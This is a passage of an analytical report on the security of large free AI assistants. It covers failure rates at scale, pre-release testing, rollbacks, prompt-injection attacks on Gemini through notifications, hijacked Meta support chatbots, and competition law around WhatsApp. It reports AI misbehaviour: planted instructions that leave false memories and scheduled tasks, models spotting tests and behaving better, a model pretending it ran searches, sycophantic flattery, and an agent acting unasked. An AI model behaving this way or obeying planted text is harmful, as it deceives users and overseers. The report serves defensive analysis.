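According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, the marketing software company SE Ranking found that 14.35% of ChatGPT ads had no topical connection to the prompt, and that the share was more than half in categories such as relationships. An irrelevant ad is not a security problem in itself, but it suggests that the system still assesses conversations fairly roughly.

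Removing ads would not remove scams. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's ordinary answers, TechSpot's *PSA* reported.

An ad can also target the assistant instead of the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can buy ordinary ads to put malicious content in front of an agent that browses the web. The paper itself studies outside tools that insert ads into the results they return to a model, so the model receives the ads along with the rest of its input. ChatGPT's ads are safer in this respect because the model cannot see them by default, but a user can add an ad's text to the conversation by sharing the ad to ask about it. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence those answers, but its help page describes no tests with instructions planted in an ad.

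Labels may not be enough to protect users. *Ads for Agents* also cites studies in which people often failed to recognize ads in chatbot answers, even when the answers carried a disclosure. The researchers in those studies wrote the ads themselves, and an ad in a separate box below the answer is probably easier to spot.

### Are free services less secure?

A provider earning 8 cents a month from a user has little to spend on checking that user's conversations. In the earlier example, an answer from Luna costs a fortieth of a cent. Having GPT-6.1 Sol check the whole 1,300-token exchange would cost about a quarter of a cent, ten times as much. A provider under pressure to save money would use a small classifier or check only some conversations.

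But many safety costs do not grow with the number of users. A safety team that cost $100 million a year would come to about 8 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, and free users would benefit as much as subscribers. A small paid service could spend far more per customer and still be unable to afford such a team.

The provider of a free service also has a reason to remove anything that discourages people from using it, including logins and warnings. Removing the login makes limits easier to evade, but it lets people use the service without giving their name. There appears to be no public evidence that a provider removed a login or warning to save money.

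Ads may give a provider a reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones have room for more ads. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that technology companies tend to put ad revenue ahead of ethics. It cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Facebook kept allowing fraudulent ads and ads that harmed young people's mental health after it knew about the harm. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) warns that assistants could manipulate their users on behalf of advertisers.

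OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent on ChatGPT or use ads to keep people there longer. It currently has an incentive to keep calls to its phone line short, since a longer call costs it more and apparently earns it nothing. Spoken ads would change that incentive, because longer calls could then bring in revenue.

Large free services also have security advantages. A provider can fix many problems on its own servers, as Google did with the notification attacks, and the fix protects free and paying users at the same time. Flaws in the messaging app itself, however, require users to update the app.

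Heavy use also lets a provider discover new attacks sooner. If one conversation in a million contains a new kind of attack, a service with 1,000 conversations a day will encounter it about once in three years, while a service with 100 million will encounter it 100 times a day. The provider still has to recognize the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024, but that count doesn't measure what share of abuse OpenAI finds. Some of these networks also used other companies' models, so a ban may only send them elsewhere.

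Charging everyone would make quota evasion more expensive and would usually give the provider a payment card to link to each user. It would also exclude people who cannot pay or have no card, including some who rely on a basic phone. Some users would look for a free alternative, and the fake ChatGPT campaign shows that criminals are ready to offer one.

### Do free and paying users get different safeguards?

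OpenAI says free users may see ads and get lower limits and fewer features. According to The Keyword, marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can opt out, while Plus and Enterprise subscribers have none. So free users get weaker privacy by default. *Ads in ChatGPT* does not describe any difference between plans in moderation or protection against prompt injection, but a page about ads might not mention one.

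Free users may also get smaller models, but these are not always easier to attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the weakest model was the hardest to hijack with a hidden voice. Free accounts tend to have fewer tools for a hijacker to misuse, so subscribers are probably more exposed to prompt injection.

Jailbreaks may succeed more often on a free plan, since a smaller model may refuse less reliably and a cheaper classifier may miss more. Researchers could test this by sending the same harmful and harmless requests through free and paid accounts and comparing how often each complies. Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one would take roughly 430 harmful requests on each plan, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed its models. No such comparison appears to be public.

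## Why are failures hard to contain once millions of people use the service?

Even a very rare failure happens often on a service of ChatGPT's size. In September 2026 OpenAI put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 1.2 billion, as ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported. Suppose each of them has ten conversations a week, and one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong, for example because the assistant gives dangerous medical advice or sends a private email to a stranger. The number of serious failures would be:

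1.2 billion × 10 ÷ 1 million = 12,000 a week

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had ten conversations a week, and one conversation in a million failed, there would be 12,000 failures a week, or more than one a minute. The ten conversations and the failure rate are assumptions, and the 1.2 billion includes people using the website and phone apps. For speech, Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, reports a figure of 250 million weekly users from Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, though it includes people who only dictate text. Under the same assumptions, that group would have 2,500 failures a week.

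The failure rate can also jump when somebody publishes an attack. Many people talk to copies of the same model, so an attack that works on one person's assistant will probably work on others. If 100,000 people each tried a jailbreak once and it worked one time in ten, they would cause about 10,000 failures, nearly as many as happen by accident in a week.

### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

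Suppose a provider tests an assistant n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So a provider that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs about 3/p tests without a failure, or about three million tests for a rate of one in a million.

An assistant that passed all three million tests could still fail almost 12,000 times a week. To show that it would fail less than once a week, the provider would need 36 billion tests without a failure, three times the number of conversations the service has in a week.

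Judging the results of three million tests is a bigger obstacle than the cost of running the model. At OpenAI's prices in late November, three million short text exchanges would cost $750 with GPT-6 Luna and $75,000 with GPT-6 Astra, and three million five-minute calls with GPT-Live-1 would cost $750,000. If an automated grader wrongly marked one good answer in 1,000 as a failure, staff would have to review about 3,000 false alarms before they could say that there had been no real failures. The tests also have to resemble what people will ask, including people trying to break the assistant.

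Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to predict rare failures from small tests. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. They note that a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of questions, while a public model answers billions of requests a day. They estimate the probability that each question will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A question that the model almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in many tries.

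The highest of these probabilities rise regularly as the number of questions grows, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10⁴ tries. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line means assuming that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, to about 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 in the largest actual test, which had only 1,000 questions.

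Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for an early warning but not for deciding that a service is safe. The method also assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, so it cannot predict a new kind of attack.

### Replaying real conversations

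OpenAI has tested a way to use real conversations to predict a model's failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next answer. Automated graders counted the problems in these answers to forecast how the model would behave after release. Once it was released, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

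When a problem's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But in forecasts of 20 kinds of problem for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

It also underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the live service, which they say they have since addressed.

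Replaying conversations has an advantage over ordinary tests, which models can often recognize. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it will with the public. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of ordinary tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

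A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. On the assumptions above, it would occur 1,200 times a week on the live service.

Tools also make testing harder, because testers cannot let an unreleased model send real messages or delete real files. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools' responses in coding work by OpenAI employees. After all their improvements to the imitations, a third model did no better than guessing at telling them from real responses. A phone assistant that reads notifications from strangers would need its own version of the test that includes hostile messages.

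### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update within days. The update had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more *sycophantic*, which means that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company gives these dates:

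- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began to release the update.
- Friday 25 April: the release was complete.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching user feedback and internal data, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI started to restore the earlier version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

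OpenAI restored the earlier ChatGPT model for free users first and for paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

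The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers, which favors a flattering model.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates. It did not estimate how many people had acted on bad advice during those five days.

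### Repairs that took months

Google took much longer to stop the attack in which a notification made Gemini act on a misleading "yes". SafeBreach reported it on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed 89 days later, on 14 November, that its improved classifier blocked it. Users may have been exposed for a shorter or longer time than that, because Google may have finished the work before confirming it, and the flaw probably existed before SafeBreach found it.

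OpenAI could go back to a version of GPT-4o that it knew to be better, but Google had no earlier version of Gemini that was immune to planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues told Google about their calendar attacks in February 2025, and Google had fixed them by the summer. Six months after that report, SafeBreach's second attack got past the defenses Google had added, and the underlying weakness was still open to attack in November, when Google confirmed the second repair.

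In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support chatbot that criminals used to steal Instagram accounts, according to РБК-Україна's *Чат-бот Instagram сам віддавав хакерам чужі профілі*. The chatbot could change the email address linked to an account. It sent the confirmation code to the new address, which proved only that the person asking could read that mailbox. The owner got no warning at the old address.

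Analysts cited by РБК-Україна say the method had worked since February, which conflicts with a March launch. Either way, the thefts went on for months, and the criminals took thousands of accounts, including the archived Obama White House page, where they posted pro-Iranian slogans. They also resold short, rare usernames, two of which observers valued at more than $1 million together. Videos explaining the method circulated on Telegram, so the number of attackers could grow quickly.

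An Instagram spokesman said Meta had fixed the problem with an emergency patch. Reports conflict on whether two-factor login protected people. The fault was easier to repair than Gemini's, since ordinary software could have refused to change an address until the owner confirmed the change through the old one. Meta seems to have been slow to notice the thefts or to connect them with the chatbot.

### What a provider can and cannot undo

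All of these companies could quickly change their service for everyone from their own servers. A faulty update reaches everyone the same way, as GPT-4o's did in about a day, and a later fix on the server doesn't undo all the damage.

| What went wrong | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| The model gives bad answers | The provider, for everyone at once |
| The assistant stored a false memory | The provider, if it can tell planted memories from real ones, or else each user |
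| An attacker scheduled a task | The provider or the user, but the task runs until one of them cancels it |
| The assistant sent a message | Nobody, once someone has read it |
| A stranger copied a conversation | Nobody |
| A self-hosted agent has a known flaw | Each owner, by installing the new version |

False memories are hard to clean up. In SafeBreach's test, Gemini stored a false name after the user appeared to agree to it. If Google deleted every memory that lacked the user's consent, it would miss this one, because the record contained a "yes". Deleting every memory saved just after Gemini had read notifications would also remove some real ones. Cleanup would be easier if the software recorded, next to each memory, which outside text the assistant had just read.

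A scheduled task planted by an attacker keeps running after the initial attack. If someone had planted SafeBreach's daily message-reading task on the day of the report, it would have run about 89 times before Google confirmed the fix. Each run would also have given any other planted message a new chance to take effect. A classifier that blocks new attacks does not by itself cancel a task that is already scheduled.

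Meta suspended chat sharing in its AI assistant, Muse, in October 2026, after the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 shared links in public records of domain-name lookups, which list the web addresses that people's devices look up. The addresses contained the titles of the conversations, and anyone who had a link could read the chat without signing in. WAM's *Meta suspends Muse chat-sharing feature over privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Claroc's researchers opened several hundred of the links and that some of the chats contained loan applications, confidential notes from job interviews and bank fraud alerts with partial account details. Meta can stop people from creating links and can disable the old ones, but it cannot remove the titles from other organizations' records or recover copies that strangers have saved.

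The provider of a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw can't install updates for its users, so OpenClaw's fix for contact names and locations helps only the people who install it. There seems to be no public count of how many have. Imperva notes that OpenClaw keeps its memory by default, so an agent could still hold a malicious instruction after the update. Its researchers also warn that people might pass on a contact card or location thousands of times without seeing the instruction inside it.

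### Staged release

A provider can limit the damage from a new version by giving it to a small share of users first. If OpenAI released an update to 1% of ChatGPT's users, a failure that affects one conversation in a million would happen 120 times a week instead of 12,000.

The small group also makes the failure harder to notice. If people report one serious failure in 100, OpenAI would expect 1.2 reports a week from the 1% group and would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one in the first week. With a group of 0.1%, the chance would be 11%. To find rare failures this way, a provider has to use a fairly large group or wait for weeks, and it can easily miss one report among thousands of ordinary complaints.

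Staged release also does a poor job of catching attacks. A criminal who knows that a new version is on trial can wait to attack until everyone has it. On an ordinary phone line, the provider would have to choose the trial group by phone number, so a caller who forges numbers could try both versions.

A provider can also expand an assistant's permissions in stages. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced *dots*, personal agents that are always on and can act without a request. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered them on its Pro plan and some business plans, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan in December. Dots can make purchases only for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and the user confirms every payment. A payment failure will therefore affect fewer people than if OpenAI had opened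 purchases to everyone who has a dot.

### Monitoring and bug bounties

After a release, the provider can watch for complaints, run graders on samples of conversations, and count actions such as messages sent. OpenAI found the flattery problem in two days of monitoring because it affected a great many people, who complained in public. A slower or smaller change may not stand out. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical problem varied more over the life of one model than it changed between that model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that variation, but a small rise in the week after a release is still weak evidence about the new version.

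Always-on agents need closer monitoring than chatbots because they may make mistakes while the user is asleep. If an agent behaves suspiciously overnight, the provider could pause it and ask the user about it in the morning.

In a *bug bounty*, a company invites outsiders to report flaws and pays for useful reports. SafeBreach sent its findings to one such program, the Google Vulnerability Reward Program. Bounties work well for a flaw that a researcher can demonstrate, such as a notification that opens a window. They work less well for a fault like flattery, which a researcher can't prove with a single conversation. They also depend on who finds the flaw first. The people who found the weakness in Meta's support chatbot could make more money by selling usernames than by reporting it.

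### Rollback and removing a tool

A *rollback* restores an earlier version of the model. It worked for GPT-4o because the earlier version did not have the fault, but it also removed the update's improvements, such as fresher information. If an update adds both a new defense against prompt injection and a new fault, a rollback removes both. A provider that keeps its classifiers and confirmation steps in separate software can restore the old model without losing them.

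OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions before it restored the earlier version. Changing the instructions is the quickest repair because the provider only has to edit text, but the model may not follow the new instructions reliably. It makes sense for the first few hours.

Removing a tool is more dependable, and it affects only the people who use that tool. During the 89 days, Google could have blocked this attack completely by stopping Gemini from reading notifications for anyone, but that would have hurt drivers and blind users. Removing only the smart-home and Zoom tools would have been less disruptive, but Gemini could still have read out the faked messages.

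A provider can build a separate switch for each tool in advance and test that the assistant still works without it. Otherwise, staff may discover during an attack that turning off one tool breaks several others, or that the assistant tells people it has sent a message when it has not.

### What people lose when an assistant is switched off

The most drastic step is to suspend a whole channel. If one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong, suspending the channel prevents one failure for every million conversations blocked. That is too disruptive for most faults, but it becomes reasonable if the failures are very severe or an attack has raised the rate to, say, one conversation in 100.

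Losing the service affects some users more than others. Someone with a laptop can switch to another assistant within a minute, but a caller with a basic phone may have no alternative. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Some of them would be in a crisis when the service stopped. A phone line that goes out of service should at least play a recorded message with emergency numbers, and a chat contact should show a notice that it is unavailable, so that people do not look for a replacement and find an impostor.

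ChatGPT's removal from WhatsApp shows what a shutdown looks like, although Meta's business terms caused it, not a security problem. Insider.gr's *Η Κομισιόν πρεσάρει τη Meta για τα ανταγωνιστικά AI chatbots στo WhatsApp* dates Meta's announcement to 15 October 2025, three months before the January deadline for saving chats. In an emergency, users might have no time to save them. If Meta had needed to suspend Meta AI for security reasons while its rivals were shut out, WhatsApp users would have had no general assistant in the app.

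A provider can make a shutdown less disruptive by first turning off the tools but still answering questions, then stopping the use of long-term memory, and closing the channel only if the model's plain answers are themselves dangerous. Nobody can do this centrally for self-hosted agents. Their owners keep the service when a company shuts down, but an agent that an attacker has taken over also keeps running until its owner notices.

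### How incidents become known

Most of the incidents in this section became public through outsiders. Researchers disclosed the Gemini flaw and the Muse links, and an online investigator known as ZachXBT drew attention to the stolen Instagram accounts. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reported that Muse had taken actions nobody asked for. It cited internal posts in which Meta employees worried that the agent might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These posts do not prove a leak, but without the report, the public would not have known there was anything to investigate.

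OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is more useful than any of these because it gives dates, a cause and the warnings the company overlooked. OpenAI wrote it after a failure that millions of people could see. Companies have less reason to explain a failure that nobody outside has noticed, unless a law requires it.

Public databases collect reports, but their counts are hard to interpret. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the notification attack, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for its classification. The entry is classified as an "incident", the category for harm, because researchers had exploited the flaw in demonstrations and it could have hurt people. By that standard, a laboratory test counts the same as the theft of thousands of accounts. The number of entries therefore cannot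 show whether assistants are getting safer, since it could rise because researchers ran more tests.

Victims cannot report an attack until they notice it. Instagram users learned that something was wrong when they could no longer log in. Providers could help by telling people directly when a flaw may have affected their account and showing them which memories and scheduled tasks to check.

SafeBreach published its research on 3 June 2026, 201 days after Google confirmed the fix. Researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing so that criminals cannot use the method. But people whose Gemini had stored a false memory or a nightly task in the autumn of 2025 had little reason to look for it until the following summer, unless Google had contacted them privately.

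## Who is responsible for security: the provider, the channel owner or the state?

No single company can secure an assistant that people reach through another company's app or phone network. Governments can order any of the companies involved to act. Competition authorities in Europe and Brazil have spent the past year examining who may offer an assistant on WhatsApp, while much less attention has gone to who pays when an assistant emails a user's calendar to a stranger.

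### What each party can control

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, tools, long-term memory, classifiers and usage limits | Confirm who is holding a phone |
| Channel owner | Account registration, verified marks, spam detection and which companies may connect | Inspect another company's model or memory |
| Phone companies | Caller signatures, call blocking, tracing and the assignment of numbers | Judge what an assistant tells a caller |
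| User | Permissions, linked accounts, a registration PIN and app updates | See an instruction hidden in a contact card |

Many attacks involve several of these parties. When Zenity's researchers made ChatGPT Atlas send phishing messages to a user's WhatsApp contacts, either OpenAI or Meta could have limited the damage on its own by capping the number of new recipients. Meta could have done this without reading the messages, because it can see how many an account sends and how quickly.

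Cooperation matters more for phone calls, because OpenAI can use a call's STIR/SHAKEN grade only if the phone company that receives the call passes it on.

Users can refuse permissions, but they can't inspect a provider's servers. Someone who hosts their own agent, such as OpenClaw, has far more responsibility because they do much of the provider's job.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

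Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. On 15 October 2025 Meta added a clause to its terms that barred "AI Providers" from using the API if AI was the main thing they offered, and Meta could decide "in its sole discretion" whether it was. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer its customers. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), from a case before CADE, Brazil's competition authority, quotes the clause in full.

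The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on WhatsApp, according to the Italian Competition Authority (2025). For three months after that, Meta let developers send an automatic reply telling users where else to find their assistant.

Meta told CADE that chatbots had put unexpected demand on WhatsApp's infrastructure and that chatbot users needed support WhatsApp was not prepared to give. It also objected that it earned nothing from the chatbots. Meta charges companies for marketing messages, for notices such as payment reminders and for login codes. Replies to a customer are free for 24 hours after the customer writes, and each new message from the customer restarts the 24 hours. Meta expects companies that use free replies to buy the other kinds of message. A general assistant mostly replies, so it can hold a conversation of any length without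 paying Meta.

That is a fair reason to charge assistants something but a weaker reason to ban them, especially since OpenAI had offered staff and money to help run the infrastructure. Elcano, the Spanish company behind the assistant Luzia, asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message. The Italian Competition Authority found that neither the offer nor the request had any result.

In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the clause in Italy. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. CADE's investigators issued a similar order in Brazil on 12 January 2026, with a fine of 250,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. They thought a total ban looked disproportionate because Meta would keep offering its own assistant to WhatsApp's more than 150 million Brazilian users. A court suspended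 the Brazilian order, then reinstated it on 3 March.

### From a ban to a fee

The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the EU, opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. On 4 March 2026, two days after replying to the Commission's formal objections, Meta replaced the ban with a fee. The Commission says in *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* that the fee has the same effect as the ban. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

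On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. It provisionally found that Meta appeared to have held a dominant position in consumer messaging since at least January 2023, and to have abused it by refusing access to infrastructure it had built for other companies and previously opened to them (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order protects rivals while the investigation continues, and the Commission could still decide that Meta broke no law.

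The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

Meta said the Commission had decided that "some of the largest companies in the world" could use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European companies that pay for it, ABC News reported. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, but she did not give the amount. Even a small fee could matter to a free service. If Meta charged one cent per reply, the average of 8 cents a month that ChatGPT earns from ads per user would pay for eight replies.

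A fee also led to a ruling against Meta in Brazil. In April the competition authority, CADE (2026), upheld a finding that Meta had violated the authority's order by changing the terms so that it could charge for chatbot messages while the order was in force.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal as of early December.

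### Was the ban a security measure?

Meta's reasons, as Gomes records them, concern capacity, support and payment, not prompt injection, impostors or stolen conversations. Meta did warn that heavy traffic could interrupt WhatsApp, which is a security problem in the broad sense. But limiting how many messages each assistant can send would address overload without removing every assistant except Meta's.

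The ban's wording also makes it a poor security control. Poke, an assistant that worked through WhatsApp, can connect to a user's email, calendar and files, so a hijacker could do a lot of harm with it. ChatGPT on WhatsApp receives only what its user sends. The ban excluded both, yet it allowed a hotel's booking chatbot even if the hotel had secured it badly. A rule meant to reduce attacks would have depended on what an assistant could read and do, and on how its provider had tested it.

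One part of the clause does protect data. A business can hire an AI company to run its WhatsApp customer service, but it must not let anyone use the resulting data to train AI models, except a model for the business's exclusive use.

EU law would have allowed Meta to defend its ban on security grounds. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the ban was unlawful under the Android Auto judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited a dominant company's right to refuse access to a platform it built for others to use. Under the same judgment, a company may refuse access that would endanger the platform's integrity or security. Meta would have needed evidence of a specific danger, and the public accounts of its defense do not describe any.

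A channel owner can use its power to exclude assistants to protect security or to hold back competitors, and in Meta's case the evidence points much more to the second. Ribera said Meta gave "no convincing justification" and appeared to be using WhatsApp's reach to favor its own assistant. Meta's complaint about free use suggests it also wanted to be paid.

The Commission's order could make genuine security rules harder to introduce, because Meta must restore the terms it had before 15 October 2025. Meta can presumably still remove an assistant that breaks the ordinary rules of that time, for example by sending spam. But a new requirement, such as a prompt-injection test before an assistant may connect, would add a condition to those terms. The Commission's announcement does not mention an exception for security. Meta's safest course would be to agree on any such test with the Commission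 first and apply it to Meta AI as well.

### Opening Android to other assistants

The security argument is stronger in a parallel case about Android phones. In July 2026 the Commission specified which Android features Google must open to competing assistants under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology platforms. The features include voice activation and the permissions assistants need to act in other apps, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) by the London law firm Macfarlanes. Google has appealed and asked the court to suspend the measures until it rules. Macfarlanes sees the case as a test of when privacy concerns override duties to open a platform.

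A rival assistant with those permissions would be exposed to attacks like SafeBreach's on Gemini, and Google's classifier would not automatically protect it. Each new assistant would need its own defenses, and some providers' defenses would be poor.

However, Google already gives these permissions to Gemini, which researchers hijacked twice. If Google demanded standards from rivals that Gemini did not meet, it would be protecting its market share more than its users. Android could enforce some protections for every assistant, such as a confirmation button that only a physical touch can press. The measures give access only to eligible companies, so the eligibility rules could sensibly include a minimum security standard.

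### The law in December 2026

Several laws apply to parts of these services. Few of them deal with an assistant that a stranger has taken over.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Covers free services | Covers security failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Yes | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Yes, if the supply is commercial | Yes |
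| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and other intermediaries | Handle reports of illegal content and appeals | Yes | Only indirectly |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Whoever makes a call | Get consent before using an artificial voice | Yes | No |
| California and New York companion laws | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose the AI and respond to suicide risk | Yes | No |
| China's rules on human-like services | Providers of those services | Disclose the AI and limit emotional harm | Yes | In part |

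Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must do this no later than the first interaction, so on a phone line the notice would normally be part of the greeting. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave providers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but they left this duty in place.

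The rule helps people who might mistake a lifelike voice for a person. It does little against impostors, because a fake ChatGPT could truthfully announce that it is an AI. The Act's cybersecurity requirements apply only to high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. An everyday assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, though the model behind it may be one of the most capable.

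The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to addressing attacks on assistants. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix, and inform affected users. Most of the Act's other security duties begin in December 2027.

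The Act covers an app and the servers its maker runs to make the app work. This should include the WhatsApp and ChatGPT apps. It probably doesn't include 1-800-ChatGPT, because the caller uses an ordinary phone and no software from OpenAI.

The "actively exploited" test is also narrow, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. SafeBreach's notification attack would not have met it, because there was no sign of criminal use, so Google could have taken the same 89 days to fix the flaw without reporting anything. The thefts of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot would have been more likely to meet the test if they had happened after the duty began, but the 24 hours would have started only when Meta became aware of the flaw.

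The Digital Services Act deals mainly with illegal content that users post. Platforms must offer an easy way to report it and a way to challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on both points legally binding for Facebook and Instagram. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Violations of the Act can bring fines of up to 6% of global turnover (Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*).

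Private WhatsApp messages largely fall outside the law on online platforms. An assistant's answers are also hard to classify, because they come from the company's own model rather than from users. Someone wrongly blocked from a phone assistant would probably get more help from the provider's appeal form than from this law.

### Rules in the United States and China

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent, and recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. The rule applies to scam calls made with voice agents, but not to calls that people make to 1-800-ChatGPT.

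A US case shows how responsibility can fall on two parties at once. Two days before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for forging the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had given the calls an A grade, thereby vouching for a number the caller had no right to use, agreed to pay $1 million.

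State laws on companion chatbots concern emotional dependence and self-harm. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a person. Operators must do this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues, either aloud or in writing. California's law took effect in January 2026 and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws require operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts.

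California's companion chatbot law excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service. It could cover a general assistant with long-term memory if the assistant can sustain a relationship and meet a person's social needs. An assistant that forgets each caller is less likely to be covered, so a provider could reduce both its legal duties and its security risk by leaving memory off.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, target services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, to prompt them to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if someone threatened suicide. It also made providers responsible for network and data security and required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users.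 The draft was broader than the American laws, though plain question-and-answer services are not the main target.

### The case for making providers liable

The usual economic argument for liability is that the party best able to prevent harm at a reasonable cost should pay to prevent it. For a hijacked assistant, that party is normally the provider, which chooses which tools the model can use and whether ordinary software must confirm an action. Users cannot inspect any of this, and users of a free service cannot protest by cancelling a subscription.

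EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over a network, and covers products supplied free in the course of business. A company's liability does not shrink because a criminal, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

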